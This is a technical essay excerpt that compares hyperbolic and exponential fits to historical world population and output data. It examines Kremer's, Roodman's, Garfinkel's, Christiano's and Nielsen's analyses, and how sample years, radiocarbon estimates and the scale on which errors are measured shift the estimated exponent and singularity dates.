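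Christiano still thinks growth clearly accelerated at some point, and illustrates this by extrapolating backwards. Population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At the same rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten millennia before that, whereas the standard estimate is about 42-fold. But if the figure for the year 0 is too low and population only doubled by 1500, the same extrapolation gives a 100-fold increase. That is much closer to the standard estimate, given how poor the early data are.

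Christiano points out that discarding the figures for 1 to 1500 removes one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration but also one of the main pieces of evidence against it, because growth in those centuries was slower than a hyperbolic model would predict. That leaves very slow ancient growth and fast modern growth, which a hyperbola and a series of growth modes can both fit.

AI Impacts mentions Hanson's complaints about the figures from before 10,000 BCE but reports that its overall conclusions don't seem to be sensitive to them. Its main conclusion, that history is consistent with large future increases in growth, is so broad that it would probably hold under almost any change to those figures.

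The exponent, B, depends on which population series is used. Deevey's estimates start with 125,000 people in 1 million BCE, growing at about 0.0003% a year. Roodman reports that Hanson's replacements start with 20,000 people in 2 million BCE and reach half a million by 750,000 BCE, which implies growth of about 0.00026% a year. Comparing each starting point with 1960, when 3 billion people were growing at 2.0% a year, gives B = 0.87 for Deevey and 0.75 for Hanson. Both are well above zero, but at a growth rate of 3%, the lower value would lengthen the wait for a singularity from 38 years to 44.

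### Fitting population or income instead of output

Roodman also fitted the model to world population, world income per person and French income per person, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The table's margins are one standard error. The "date from 10,000 BCE" is the median explosion date when the fitted model starts at the beginning of the series. The fitted growth rates again come from the identity.

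| Quantity | B | Date from 2019 | Date from 10,000 BCE | Fitted growth in 2019 | Actual growth, 2000–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.552 ± 0.049 | 2047 ± 8 | 1527 | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| World population | 0.558 ± 0.068 | 2175 ± 48 | 1831 | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| World income per person | 1.699 ± 0.335 | 2028 ± 5 | 6822 BCE | 6.5% | 2.5% |
| French income per person | 0.945 ± 0.262 | 2065 ± 43 | 6674 BCE | 2.3% | 0.7% |

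Output and population have almost the same exponent, which is unsurprising because population growth accounts for most output growth before modern times. This exponent is about half the one Kremer's regression gives for population. Population's singularity date is 128 years later than output's because its fitted growth rate is less than a fifth as high, which makes the time to the singularity more than five times as long for the same B. Roodman attributes the delay to the worldwide fall in fertility.

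Population is also the only one of the four series whose fitted growth rate for 2019 is close to the actual rate. Someone who trusted population more than output for that reason would expect no singularity until well into the next century. Davidson's statement that alternative series still put explosive growth before 2100 applies to the two income series but not to population.

Simulations from the income fits look reasonable when they start in 2019 but absurd when they start in 10,000 BCE, where half of the simulated histories of world income explode by 6822 BCE. The model makes growth depend on the current level of income, but world income per person in Roodman's series rises only from $400 in 10,000 BCE to $467 in the year 1, then to $712 in 1820 and $9,663 in 2019. Matching the sudden modern rise requires a steep exponent, and the resulting fit gives too much growth at low incomes. At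 $400, Roodman's fitted parameters imply growth of about 0.017% a year, more than ten times the rate in the data. Without random shocks, an economy starting at that income would explode in roughly 2,400 years.

France shows the same problem more clearly. Its income per person, in 2011 dollars, was $1,853 in 1400 and $1,867 in 1820, with some ups and downs in between, and then rose to $3,086 by 1870. No rule that depends only on income can explain why France stayed at roughly the same income for four centuries and then took off from it. The medieval figures are better than most, since they draw on wages and prices in documents such as the records of work on Chartres Cathedral. But the series has no French data before the year 1 and uses the world figures for 10,000 and 5000 BCE.

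Roodman also prefers output on theoretical grounds, because a society can reinvest it in people, equipment and research, which then produce more output. Income per person doesn't feed back on itself in this way, because extra output may lead to a larger population instead of higher incomes. A proper model of income per person would also have to include population.

Formal tests detect only some of this. The first checks whether each observation is equally likely to fall at any percentile of its predicted distribution, as it should be if the model is right. World income fails this test (p = 0.019), but French income passes (p = 0.43), perhaps because it has only 21 observations. The second checks whether each observation's percentile is unrelated to the next one's. Output and population do worse on this test than either income series.

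The standard errors don't help identify the bad fits either, because they are calculated assuming the model is correct. The smallest standard error for a singularity date, five years, comes from the fit to world income per person.

### What radiocarbon dates add

All of these refits rely on much the same early population figures. Splitting the world into regions that had little contact before 1500 could provide separate tests, but Roodman found too little data for that. Eurasia dominates the world total, so fitting it alone changes little, and McEvedy and Jones give figures for the Americas at only seven dates before European contact.

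Radiocarbon dates provide a largely independent source of population estimates. Larger populations leave behind more charcoal, bone and other material that archaeologists can date. Researchers collect thousands of dates from a region, convert each into a probability distribution over calendar years, and add the distributions together. They use the height of the resulting curve as a measure of relative population. Older material is more likely to have decayed or washed away, so they usually adjust the early part of the curve upwards.

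Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2015), in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this method to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population there grew by an average of 0.041% a year, with a standard error of 0.003 percentage points. Studies of Europe, Australia and North America as a whole gave similar rates, even though the Europeans were farming or taking up farming and the people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers. Zahid and his colleagues conclude that a long-run rate of about 0.04%, which doubles a population every 1,700 years, was normal for most of the past 12,000 years.

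A steady growth rate of 0.04% a year poses a problem for the idea that the growth rate rose steadily with population. Zahid and colleagues report that their rate agrees with conventional estimates of 0.03% to 0.05% a year for each continent between 12,000 and 2,000 years ago, but these are averages over long periods. In Kremer's series, population grows at 0.009% a year between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, and at 0.08% a year between 4000 BCE and the year 1. A steady 0.04% would remove that acceleration.

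A higher initial growth rate would also lower the exponent B. The comparison of 10,000 BCE with 1960 in the first section gave an exponent of 0.92, using Kremer's initial rate of 0.0045% a year. Replacing only that rate, with 0.041%, gives 0.59. This is a bigger change than Roodman found from switching to DeLong's series or shifting every figure, but it assumes that the rate in a few well-studied regions applied to the whole world.

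The steady rate can't extend back indefinitely. If the population had grown by 0.04% a year to reach a billion in 1800, only a few people would have been alive 50,000 years ago. Growth must have been slower at some earlier stage, or populations must have crashed. Zahid and colleagues suggest a decline during the coldest part of the last ice age.

Growth was also uneven within the period. The population of Wyoming and Colorado often rose or fell over a century at more than ten times the long-run rate. About 10% of the time, it differed from the fitted exponential by more than a factor of 1.5. Some of the sharpest peaks probably come from the curve that converts radiocarbon ages into calendar years, but simulations showed that many of the fluctuations were too large to be caused by the curve.

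The estimated rate also depends on the correction for lost material. *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?* notes that the correction lowers growth measured over thousands of years, and that rates calculated in different ways may not be comparable. Zahid and colleagues say their results aren't sensitive to the correction, but the formula they use lowers growth in their period by about 0.012 percentage points, so without it the rate would be about 0.053%. That is still slow growth, but the change is about four times their standard error.

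Other radiocarbon studies do find that farming sped up growth. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (Downey, Bocaege and colleagues, 2014) found faster growth after farming arrived in both radiocarbon dates and cemetery data, and the two sources were significantly correlated. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models of radiocarbon dates* found a considerable shift in growth on the Japanese island of Kyushu about a century after the earliest evidence of rice farming. These results are compatible with a steady long-run average if the acceleration was temporary, for example if a population grew quickly for a few centuries after adopting farming and then stagnated for several thousand years.

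In many published radiocarbon curves, Garfinkel saw a large, concentrated burst of growth followed by a flat or declining population. Garfinkel relied on graphs and summary statistics and left the statistical analysis to a collaborator, Alex Lintz. In a master's thesis, Lintz found that larger populations did not reliably grow faster. Lintz also found a few jumps and long periods of stagnation, including thousands of years in China after farming began, with no clear overall trend until the past few centuries. Lintz warned that much of the thesis was rushed, but expected the main results to hold. These results count against a smooth hyperbola more than against Roodman's model, which allows for large random shocks.

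Christiano doubts that radiocarbon dates can measure changes in growth while people are changing how they live and what they make. Settled farmers may leave more datable material per person than foragers do, so a burst of dates could reflect a new way of life instead of a larger population. Christiano also objects that the supposed turning points differ between datasets. Two exponentials joined at a convenient date can fit the output of a continuous but noisy process quite well. Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data are approximately useless for deciding between the two views, and thought the other datasets probably were useless.

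The cemetery evidence partly addresses the objection about debris, because the proportion of young skeletons doesn't depend on how much rubbish each person left behind. It suggests that births rose after farming arrived in Europe. But it can't be used to measure death rates, as Zahid and colleagues point out, and growth is very sensitive to small differences between births and deaths. By their calculation, a population in which women have an average of 4.11 children grows at 0.04% a year, and raising the average to 4.15 doubles that rate.

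## Choosing the first and last year

The best first and last years for a data series depend on whether the fit is meant to test a theory about the past or to forecast the future. Garfinkel and Roodman disagree about the sample partly because they want to use it for different purposes.

### Testing a theory or extrapolating a trend

Garfinkel mainly wants to test Kremer's theory, in which growth sped up because larger populations come up with more ideas. Rival theories also explain the sharp rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, usually as a one-off transition. Kremer's theory differs in predicting that growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years. Garfinkel therefore argues that nearly all the useful evidence comes from before industrialization, and that the data used in a test should end by 1700 or perhaps 1500.

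A longer sample can give a positive growth exponent, B, even if the theory is wrong. Suppose a population of 4 million in 10,000 BCE grows at constant rates of 0.04% a year until 1700 and 0.8% a year from then until 1960, when it reaches about 3.4 billion. Growth is exponential in both periods, so B is zero in each. But between the first year and the last, the growth rate rises 20-fold and the population rises 860-fold, so comparing only those two years gives B = ln 20 / ln 860, or 0.44. Someone who saw only that exponent might conclude that growth had been accelerating all along.

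Roodman replied, in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, that this kind of counterexample doesn't account for the pattern of errors. A smooth curve fitted to a history with one jump would miss in the same direction for many observations in a row, which a check for correlated errors could detect. That's a fair point, but Roodman's own preferred fit to output since 10,000 BCE fails the same check (p = 0.007).

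Roodman also doubts that the theory applies only to the distant past. Kremer built on the work of the economist Paul Romer, who was trying to explain modern growth. If more people produce more ideas, the effect should appear after 1800 as well as before.

Roodman wants to use as much information as possible when forecasting. This approach comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that forecasts improve when people also consider how often similar things have happened before. Growth has changed dramatically in the past, so a forecaster who leaves out the largest recorded change may underestimate the chance of another. Garfinkel agrees that dropping the modern data from a forecast would waste information.

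Garfinkel and Roodman still disagree about how far to trust the forecast, and choosing a different sample can't settle that. Garfinkel suspects that after a recent jump in a growth rate, a hyperbola will often be the simplest curve that fits but will often predict badly, because the jump was a single event. Roodman thinks that giving the hyperbola even a little weight should noticeably raise the estimated odds of an extreme outcome.

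Ending the data in 1700 removes under 3% of the years from 10,000 BCE to 2019, but nearly half of the doublings of output in Roodman's series, which has about eight before 1700 and seven and a half after. A commenter on Garfinkel's document suggested that this explains part of the dispute. The recent centuries contain much of the evidence if growth tends to speed up once every so many doublings, but very little if it speeds up at random dates.

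An exponent fitted to the full sample is a reasonable input to a forecast, but it is weak evidence for Kremer's theory because a single jump could have produced it.

### Starting before or after 10,000 BCE

Roodman fitted the diffusion model with and without the three observations before 10,000 BCE, which are based on Deevey's population estimates. Both fits use data at ten-year intervals after 1950. The margins are one standard error.

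| | Starting in 1 million BCE | Starting in 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the start | $0.05 billion | $1.6 billion |
| B | 0.629 ± 0.041 | 0.552 ± 0.049 |
| Median singularity date, from 2019 | 2041 ± 7 | 2047 ± 8 |
| Chance that growth never takes off from the start | 61% | about 1 in 6 billion |

Removing the early observations lowers B because they imply a steeper exponent than the later ones. Output grew by about 0.0003% a year in the first interval, from 1 million to 300,000 BCE. It grew by 0.0047% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, an interval that began with an economy 32 times larger. The growth rate therefore rose 16-fold for a 32-fold rise in size, which gives an exponent of 0.79.

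The lower B accounts for about half of the six-year delay. By the identity from the first section, the longer sample implies fitted growth of 7.2% in 2019 and the shorter one 6.5%. Lowering B while holding growth at 7.2% would move the date from 2041 to 2044.

Roodman's main reason for the cut is language, which may have arisen 40,000 to 50,000 years ago. People could then share ideas far more quickly and flexibly than any earlier species, so technology may have started to develop in a new way. A model with fixed parameters would struggle to cover the periods both before and after language.

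The argument justifies dropping only two of the three observations, though, because Deevey's figure for 25,000 BCE comes well after the supposed arrival of language. A cut at 10,000 BCE is closer to the start of farming, so it fits better with Garfinkel's guess that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the variation in population before agriculture. The poor quality of the data is another good reason for the cut.

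Kremer (1993) instead starts a million years ago, because *Homo erectus* had invented tools by then and so the theory should already apply. The choice of starting date therefore depends on when one thinks the process began. Roodman only mildly prefers the later start, which changes the estimated singularity date by less than its standard error.

The chance of takeoff seems to change much more. Roodman's model includes a small depreciation term, so a very small economy tends to shrink. In the longer fit, growth and depreciation balance when output is about $0.045 billion. The series begins just above that, at $0.05 billion, so a run of bad luck can easily push the economy into permanent decline. By 10,000 BCE, output is about 36 times the break-even level, and decline is very unlikely.

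Almost all of the difference comes from this change of starting point. If the longer fit starts from output in 10,000 BCE, Roodman's formula gives a chance of about 1 in 40 million that growth never takes off. If the shorter fit starts from output in 1 million BCE, the chance is about 91%. The two fits therefore broadly agree that takeoff was far from certain a million years ago and nearly certain by the start of farming. The 61% figure is also very imprecise, with a standard error of 51 percentage points.

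If the model is right, the early odds mean that humanity was lucky. Roodman notes that only people in a history where growth took off would be around to fit such models, so their existence isn't evidence against long odds. But it seems at least as likely that the model is badly incomplete, since it has no Malthusian mechanism to steady a small population.

Kremer's main regression is less sensitive to the start date. It fixes B at 1 and estimates how much faster population grows for each extra billion people. The full sample gives 0.524 percentage points a year, and dropping everything before 200 BCE gives 0.537. Early populations and growth rates are both close to zero on this scale, so the slope mostly reflects growth in the past few centuries.

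### Stopping before industry

To see when acceleration becomes detectable, Garfinkel started with population in 10,000 BCE, added later observations one at a time, and estimated B again after each addition. With every growth rate counted equally, B was not significantly above zero until about 1750. It was, however, significantly below 1. For data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly −0.2 to 0.5. (Weighting each growth rate by the length of its interval makes B significantly positive in most of the samples.)

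The figures show why the estimate is so vague. In Roodman's series, population doubles from 50 million to 100 million between 1000 and 500 BCE, growing at 0.14% a year. Between 1200 and 1400 CE, population is about seven times its 1000 BCE level, but it falls slightly. It grows by 0.24% a year in the 16th century and 0.08% in the 17th. An equation that depends only on population can't explain much of that variation.

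An interval from −0.2 to 0.5 includes both exponential growth and growth that accelerates enough to reach infinity. It is strong evidence against B = 1, the version of the hypothesis that Garfinkel set out to test, but only weak evidence against Roodman's 0.55. Garfinkel later suggested that if growth was hyperbolic, accurate data from 5000 BCE to 1700 should give an estimate not significantly below 0.5. The upper end of the interval is almost exactly at that threshold.

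The first year also affects the result of this test. When Garfinkel fitted curves directly to population data from 5000 BCE to a couple of centuries before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential fitted better than a B = 1 hyperbola. With the 10,000 BCE figure added, the two curves fitted about equally badly.

Kremer had already tested an expanding sample, with a more favourable result. The relationship between population and its growth rate became significant by 4000 BCE, even without weighting, and stayed so until the second century CE. It was significant again in 1000 and 1100, lost significance around the time of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, and regained it before industry could have had much effect. It lost significance again for 1600 to 1650, when the Thirty Years' War devastated Central Europe and the Ming dynasty fell.

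Kremer's sample starts in 1 million BCE, so growth is almost zero in the earliest intervals and clearly higher once farming populations enter the sample. Garfinkel's sample starts around the beginning of farming, so any acceleration has to show up within the farming era. Kremer also tests a straight-line relationship instead of estimating B. That relationship is significant by 4000 BCE, which is good evidence that farmers multiplied faster than hunters, but a single jump in growth at the start of farming would also make it significant.

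### Christiano's back-projection

Christiano thinks that regressing on all the separate growth rates is a poor way to look for acceleration before 1700, and that it is better to compare growth over the longest available periods. The back-projection in the previous section makes this comparison. Fivefold growth from the year 1 to 1700 implies a 13,000-fold increase over the preceding 10,000 years at the same rate (5^(10,000/1,700)), but output in Roodman's series increased only 49-fold.

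The early data are bad, but their errors are too small to close that gap. A 13,000-fold increase would mean that output in 10,000 BCE was about $6 million, enough to support only 15,000 people at subsistence. So if the figures for the years 1 and 1700 are roughly right, growth must have been slower before the year 1 than after it.

The size of the contrast depends on the quantity projected and the last year used. Population grew only 3.6-fold between the year 1 and 1700. The table repeats the calculation with Roodman's population series, in which the actual increase from 10,000 BCE to the year 1 was 42-fold, or 0.037% a year. The last column gives a rough estimate of B, found by comparing the two growth rates and the populations at the start of each period.

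| Last year | Growth since the year 1 | Implied increase over the previous 10,000 years | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.046% a year | 95-fold | 0.05 |
| 1400 | 0.052% a year | 190-fold | 0.09 |
| 1500 | 0.064% a year | 600-fold | 0.14 |
| 1700 | 0.075% a year | 1,800-fold | 0.19 |

A doubling of the growth rate between the two periods is enough to produce the 1,800-fold figure, because the difference compounds over 10,000 years. Every value of B in the table falls inside Garfinkel's interval of −0.2 to 0.5, so the two calculations are compatible. Christiano's calculation shows that average growth rose, if the figures are right, and Garfinkel's shows that the rise was small compared with the scatter.

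Garfinkel's answer is essentially that unusually fast growth in one millennium may just be noise, so researchers should fit a model that allows for noise and see whether they can reject exponential growth. A rough check supports this. Across eight 200-year blocks from year 1 to 1600, growth averaged 0.075% a year, with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. The earlier average of 0.037% is only 1.3 standard errors lower, a gap that chance could easily produce.

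Much of the rise also comes from the end of the period. B doubles when the last year moves from 1400 to 1700. Garfinkel points out that American crops such as potatoes and maize reached Europe and Asia in those centuries and probably contributed a lot to the surge in population. A researcher could treat their arrival as a fluke that hides the underlying trend, or as a result of better ships and so as part of technological progress. Christiano adds that anyone who believes in two separate revolutions has to date the start of the industrial one to about 1500, because growth was already rising by then. On that view, a pre-industrial sample should stop in 1500.

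Christiano's reply to the point about noise is that the fit is meant to estimate how long a given growth rate usually lasts before a large acceleration, so it makes sense to average over a whole doubling. He argues that a regression on shorter intervals is more sensitive to noise and requires more assumptions about the form of the curve. Averaging over doublings is a reasonable method for forecasting, but it doesn't support the claim that pre-industrial data show a hyperbola, because those data are too noisy to distinguish a hyperbola with a modest exponent from exponential growth.

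### Stopping in 1960, 2000 or 2019

Modern data are much better, but the choice of last year still matters. Population growth peaked in the 1960s. Kremer was concerned that the last two growth rates, for the 1970s and 1980s, might reflect the fall in birth rates that comes with higher incomes, so he estimated B with and without them. With observations weighted by interval length, the estimate is 1.03 (standard error 0.08) for the full sample and 1.22 (0.11) without those decades.

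The unweighted estimates appear to move the other way, probably because Kremer's table has them in the wrong columns. It gives 1.43 for the full sample and 0.907 without the last two decades. With population in thousands, the equation with 1.43 predicts growth of 3.8% a year in the 1980s, about twice the true rate of 1.8%, so least squares is unlikely to have produced it from a sample that includes the 1980s. It fits the 1960s well, predicting 2.1% against an actual 2.0%. The equation with 0.907 predicts a much more plausible 2.2% for the 1980s.

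If the columns are swapped, stopping earlier raises B by 0.19 with weights and by about 0.5 without them. An increase would be expected, because stopping earlier removes two decades in which population rose and its growth rate fell. Kremer warns that quite different exponents fit the data almost equally well, so all four estimates are uncertain.

The last year also affects whether growth appears to follow one continuous law or to change regime at the Industrial Revolution. Kremer tested for a break in 1800 with a Chow test, which checks whether fitting an equation separately before and after a given date improves the fit by more than chance would. The full sample shows no significant break, but it is possible to find one after removing the last two decades, which contribute two growth rates to the sample.

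Moving the last year of Roodman's world output series from 2000 to 2019 lowers B from 0.595 to 0.552 and makes the median singularity date 16 years later, 2047 instead of 2031.

The singularity date would not have moved if the economy had followed the earlier fit. Without random shocks and depreciation, a curve with B = 0.595 that reaches infinity in 2031 multiplies output by 4.9 between 2000 and 2019, with growth reaching 14% a year in 2019. Actual output only doubled, growing by an average of 3.7% a year. The refit accommodated most of this shortfall by moving the singularity to a later date.

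Applying the identity to Kremer's weighted equations similarly gives a singularity in about 2003 if the last interval is the 1960s, and in about 2025 if it is the 1980s. The wait from the end of the sample to the singularity is 33 and 35 years for Kremer's population fits, and 31 and 28 years for Roodman's output fits. The similarity between the population and output waits is partly a coincidence, but within each pair the wait stays nearly constant because the product of B and the fitted growth rate hardly changes. Anyone quoting one of these dates should also give the last year of data.

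### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known singularity date has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot forecast it in 1960, when population growth was still accelerating, by assuming that the pattern of the previous two millennia would continue.

Von Foerster and his coauthors didn't mean the exact day seriously. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the original paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster probably didn't expect the singularity at all. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026), the original paper's discussion suggests that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population under control.

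The curve failed long ago, although its margin of error runs until 2032. A hyperbola with B = 1 that passes through the 1960 population and reaches infinity in November 2026 gives 7.6 billion people in 2000, when there were actually 6.1 billion, and 26 billion in 2019, when there were 7.6 billion. Like Roodman's standard errors, the five-and-a-half-year margin doesn't allow for the growth law itself ceasing to hold.

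A cruder forecast shows how closely such dates can follow the latest data. Suppose someone assumes B = 1 and uses only the most recent growth rate, so that the wait is 1 divided by that rate. With Roodman's population figures, the forecasts are:

| Latest data | Population growth | Years left | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 1.85% a year | 54 | 2014 |
| 1970–1980 | 1.85% a year | 54 | 2034 |
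| 1990–2000 | 1.43% a year | 70 | 2070 |
| 2010–2019 | 1.15% a year | 87 | 2106 |

Over the 59 years between the first and last forecasts, the predicted date moves 92 years later. A fit to two thousand years of data changes more slowly because the older observations constrain the curve, so it also takes longer to show that growth has stopped accelerating.

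## Choosing the scale on which errors are measured

Two researchers can use least squares on the same series and the same years, without weights, and still fit different curves if one measures errors in people and the other measures them as percentages. An error of 10 million people is huge for 10,000 BCE and trivial for 1990, whereas an error of 10% is equally serious at both dates.

### How a scale acts as a set of weights

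Suppose a curve is 10% above Kremer's population series in both 10,000 BCE, when there were 4 million people, and 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion. A researcher can measure the error in levels (y itself), logarithms (ln y) or reciprocals (1/y).

| Scale | Squared error, 10,000 BCE | Squared error, 1990 | Where the error counts more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels, in millions | 0.16 | 280,900 | 1990, by 1.8 million times |
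| Logarithms | 0.009 | 0.009 | Equal |
| Reciprocals, with y in billions | 517 | 0.0003 | 10,000 BCE, by 1.8 million times |

For a given percentage error, the squared error is proportional to y² in levels, constant in logarithms and proportional to 1/y² in reciprocals. Changing the population figure for 10,000 BCE to 20 million would therefore hardly affect a fit in levels, and changing the 1990 figure to 10 billion would hardly affect a fit in reciprocals.

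The direction of the error also matters. In levels, a curve at twice the true value has four times the squared error of a curve at half the true value. In reciprocals it's the other way round, and in logarithms the two errors are equal.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman points out that any curve fits any data if the error term can absorb whatever the curve misses. To compare two curves, a researcher has to assume something about the errors. Ordinary least squares treats them as independent, with the same spread at every date, so choosing a scale means finding one on which both assumptions are roughly true.

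The HYDE uncertainty ranges give a rough check on the choice of scale. In people, they are about ±4 million in 10,000 BCE, ±128 million in the year 1, ±153 million in 1700 and ±61 million in 2000. As percentages, they fall from 100% in 10,000 BCE to 1% in 2000. In reciprocals, the range for 10,000 BCE is more than 150,000 times as wide as the one for 2000. The ranges are not equally wide on any of these scales, but reciprocals are by far the worst because they give the most influence to the least reliable figures.

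Data depart from a curve because of real events as well as measurement error. Plagues and famines, for example, kill a proportion of the population, which is a good argument for measuring errors on a logarithmic scale.

### Von Foerster's logarithms

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot said they used least squares, but Roodman finds it unclear how they fitted a nonlinear equation in the age of the slide rule. He guesses that they first chose the singularity date, tc, somewhat informally. With tc fixed, ln y is a straight line against ln(tc − t), which ordinary least squares can fit. They gave their typical error as a percentage, about 7%, which is consistent with a fit in logarithms. They also gave a margin of error for the date, so they presumably had some way of comparing different dates.

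This method gives a 10% error in Roman times the same weight as one in 1950, but the exponent depends on the assumed date. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, illustrates this with a study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted population data up to 2000 using three assumed dates. The slopes were 0.88 for 2030, 1.01 for 2040 and 1.14 for 2050. The slope is 1/B, so the values of B were 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88.

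The date of the singularity matters so much because the horizontal axis is also logarithmic. Moving it from 2030 to 2050 puts it 67% further from the year 2000 but only 1% further from the year 1. The recent points shift sideways while the early ones barely move, so the slope changes.

### Nielsen's reciprocals

Plotting reciprocals avoids this problem. If B = 1, the graph of 1/y against ordinary time is a straight line that falls to zero at the singularity, so the researcher can read the date off the graph instead of assuming it. However, the method assumes that B = 1, and with any other exponent the graph is curved.

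A reciprocal graph can also make large errors in recent data look small. Yakovenko fits a nearly hyperbolic curve to population from 1700 to 2000, with a singularity in 2030. The formula gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, but the actual population was 6.1 billion. With population in billions, the reciprocals are 0.12 and 0.16, and the gap between them is no bigger than the gap a 3% error would produce in 1700. Yakovenko also adds a correction that bends the curve away from infinity, and the corrected formula gives about 5.9 billion for 2000.

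Ron Nielsen, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, relies on reciprocals more than anyone else discussed here. His *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years* (2015) fits lines of the form 1/y = a − kt, where y is world population in billions and t is the calendar year, with BCE years negative. His *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) does the same for world output, measured in billions of 1990 dollars.

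| Quantity | Period | a | k | Singularity date (a/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10,000–500 BCE | −2.282 | 0.02210 | 103 BCE |
| Population | 500–1200 CE | 6.940 | 0.003448 | 2013 |
| Population | 1400–1950 CE | 9.123 | 0.004478 | 2037 |
| Output | 1000–1955 CE | 0.01684 | 0.000008539 | 1972 |

Nielsen concludes that population growth was hyperbolic for about 89% of the past 12,000 years, in distinct periods separated by breaks, and that there was never a stagnant era followed by a takeoff. The evidence is much stronger for some of these periods than for others.

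Converted back to population, the line for 1400 to 1950 is within 9% of every figure in Kremer's series for those years, so it would fit well on any of the three scales. Population also grew about sevenfold over the period, which is enough to distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. An exponential with the same start and end points would be about 50% higher than the hyperbola in 1675.

Between 500 and 1200, however, population less than doubled. A hyperbola and an exponential that agree at both ends of this period differ by at most about 5% in between. Nielsen reports that independent estimates for these centuries lie within about 10% of their average, so these estimates can't show which curve is right.

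Most of the 89% comes from the period before 500 BCE, where reciprocals cause the most problems. Kremer's series has seven population estimates for that period, all of which Garfinkel traced to one speculative paragraph. Fitting a straight line to their reciprocals gives a singularity in about 143 CE. Changing the estimate for 5000 BCE from 5 million to 10 million moves the singularity to about 95 BCE. The same change would make no visible difference in a fit to population levels that included modern populations.

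Even when errors are measured in logarithms, there is some evidence for the acceleration before 500 BCE. Nielsen's curve typically misses Kremer's seven figures by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 1.8 for the best exponential. But seven guesses from one source are too few to establish a growth law that lasted 9,500 years.

Another problem with the output fit is that reciprocals magnify deviations at small values more than logarithms do, as Nielsen concedes. Output on the fitted curve grows about 57-fold between 1000 and 1955, so when fitting reciprocals, a given percentage error counts about 3,200 times more at the start than at the end. The figure for the year 1, which is outside the fitted period, is 77% off the curve.

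The 57-fold growth also largely determines the singularity date. By 1955 the reciprocal of output has fallen to under 2% of its value in 1000. A straight line that falls this far in 955 years will reach zero about 17 years later, in 1972. If a quantity grows many times over, a straight line through its first and last reciprocals will give a singularity soon after the last observation, whether or not the growth was hyperbolic. *Puzzling properties of the historical growth rate of income per capita explained* (Nielsen, 2016) fits a similar line to output figures that Maddison published in 2001, and output in that fit reaches infinity in 1979.

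### An exponential against a hyperbola

Garfinkel used mean squared errors to compare an exponential with a B = 1 hyperbola for pre-industrial population. The exponential fit better on data starting in 5000 BCE, but the two fit similarly poorly once the 10,000 BCE figure was added. Garfinkel's summary doesn't mention the scale, but repeating the comparison on all three scales strongly suggests which one was used. The table uses Kremer's figures up to 1500 and divides the hyperbola's mean squared error by the exponential's, so a number above 1 favours the exponential.

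| Scale | From 5000 BCE | From 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Logarithms | 18 | 1.5 |
| Reciprocals | 8.6 | 0.36 |

From 5000 BCE, the exponential fits better than the hyperbola on every scale, so that part of Garfinkel's result doesn't depend on how the errors are measured. Garfinkel also found that the two models nearly tie when 10,000 BCE is added, but this happens only when errors are measured in logarithms, so Garfinkel probably used that scale. In levels, the added observation of 4 million people doesn't change the result. In reciprocals, it becomes the most influential observation, and the hyperbola fits much better.

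The hyperbola fits best when errors are measured in reciprocals, but this is weak evidence for it. The fitted line reaches zero in about 845 CE, so the curve goes to infinity in the middle of the data and gives negative populations for the last six and a half centuries of the data. The squared error stays small because populations in the hundreds of millions have reciprocals so close to zero that missing them adds very little to the total.

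When the hyperbola is fitted to the logarithm of population from 5000 BCE onward, its errors also come in long runs of the same sign, which Roodman treats as evidence of a wrong curve. Population is below the best-fitting curve at the first five dates, above it at the next eleven and below it at the last two. The exponential's errors also come in runs, but the errors are much smaller, typically about 15%.

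All of these comparisons fix B at 1, so the exponential's win is not evidence against a hyperbola with a small exponent.

### Fitting growth rates instead

When a model is fitted to growth rates, the effect of a given percentage error in the data does not depend on population size. Over an interval of a given length, a 10% error in the starting figure changes the measured growth rate by the same amount whether the true population was 4 million or 4 billion.

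The effect of an error now depends on the length of the interval instead. A 10% error in a population figure changes annual growth by 0.002 percentage points over 5,000 years, but by 0.95 points over a decade. The squared error is 250,000 times larger for the decade. But most short intervals are recent, and recent population figures are much more accurate.

An unweighted regression on growth rates also favours recent data, though less heavily than a fit in levels does. In Kremer's series, growth rises from 0.0045% a year after 10,000 BCE to 2.0% in the 1960s. If an equation predicts half the true rate in both periods, its squared error is about 200,000 times larger for the 1960s.

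Errors in early population figures have little effect on a growth-rate regression. Suppose the population in 10,000 BCE was really 8 million, twice the figure in the data. In a reciprocal fit, the largest value would fall from 250 to 125. In a growth-rate regression, growth over the next 5,000 years would change from 0.0045% to −0.0094% a year, a difference of about 0.014 percentage points. Modern growth rates are more than 100 times that difference. For the same reason, the early data provide little evidence in this regression about whether growth accelerated before modern times.

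A researcher could try to even this out by taking logarithms of the growth rates, which would make B the slope of a straight line. But a zero or negative growth rate has no logarithm, and world population fell in the 14th century. Leaving out the intervals with no growth would make past growth look faster than it was.

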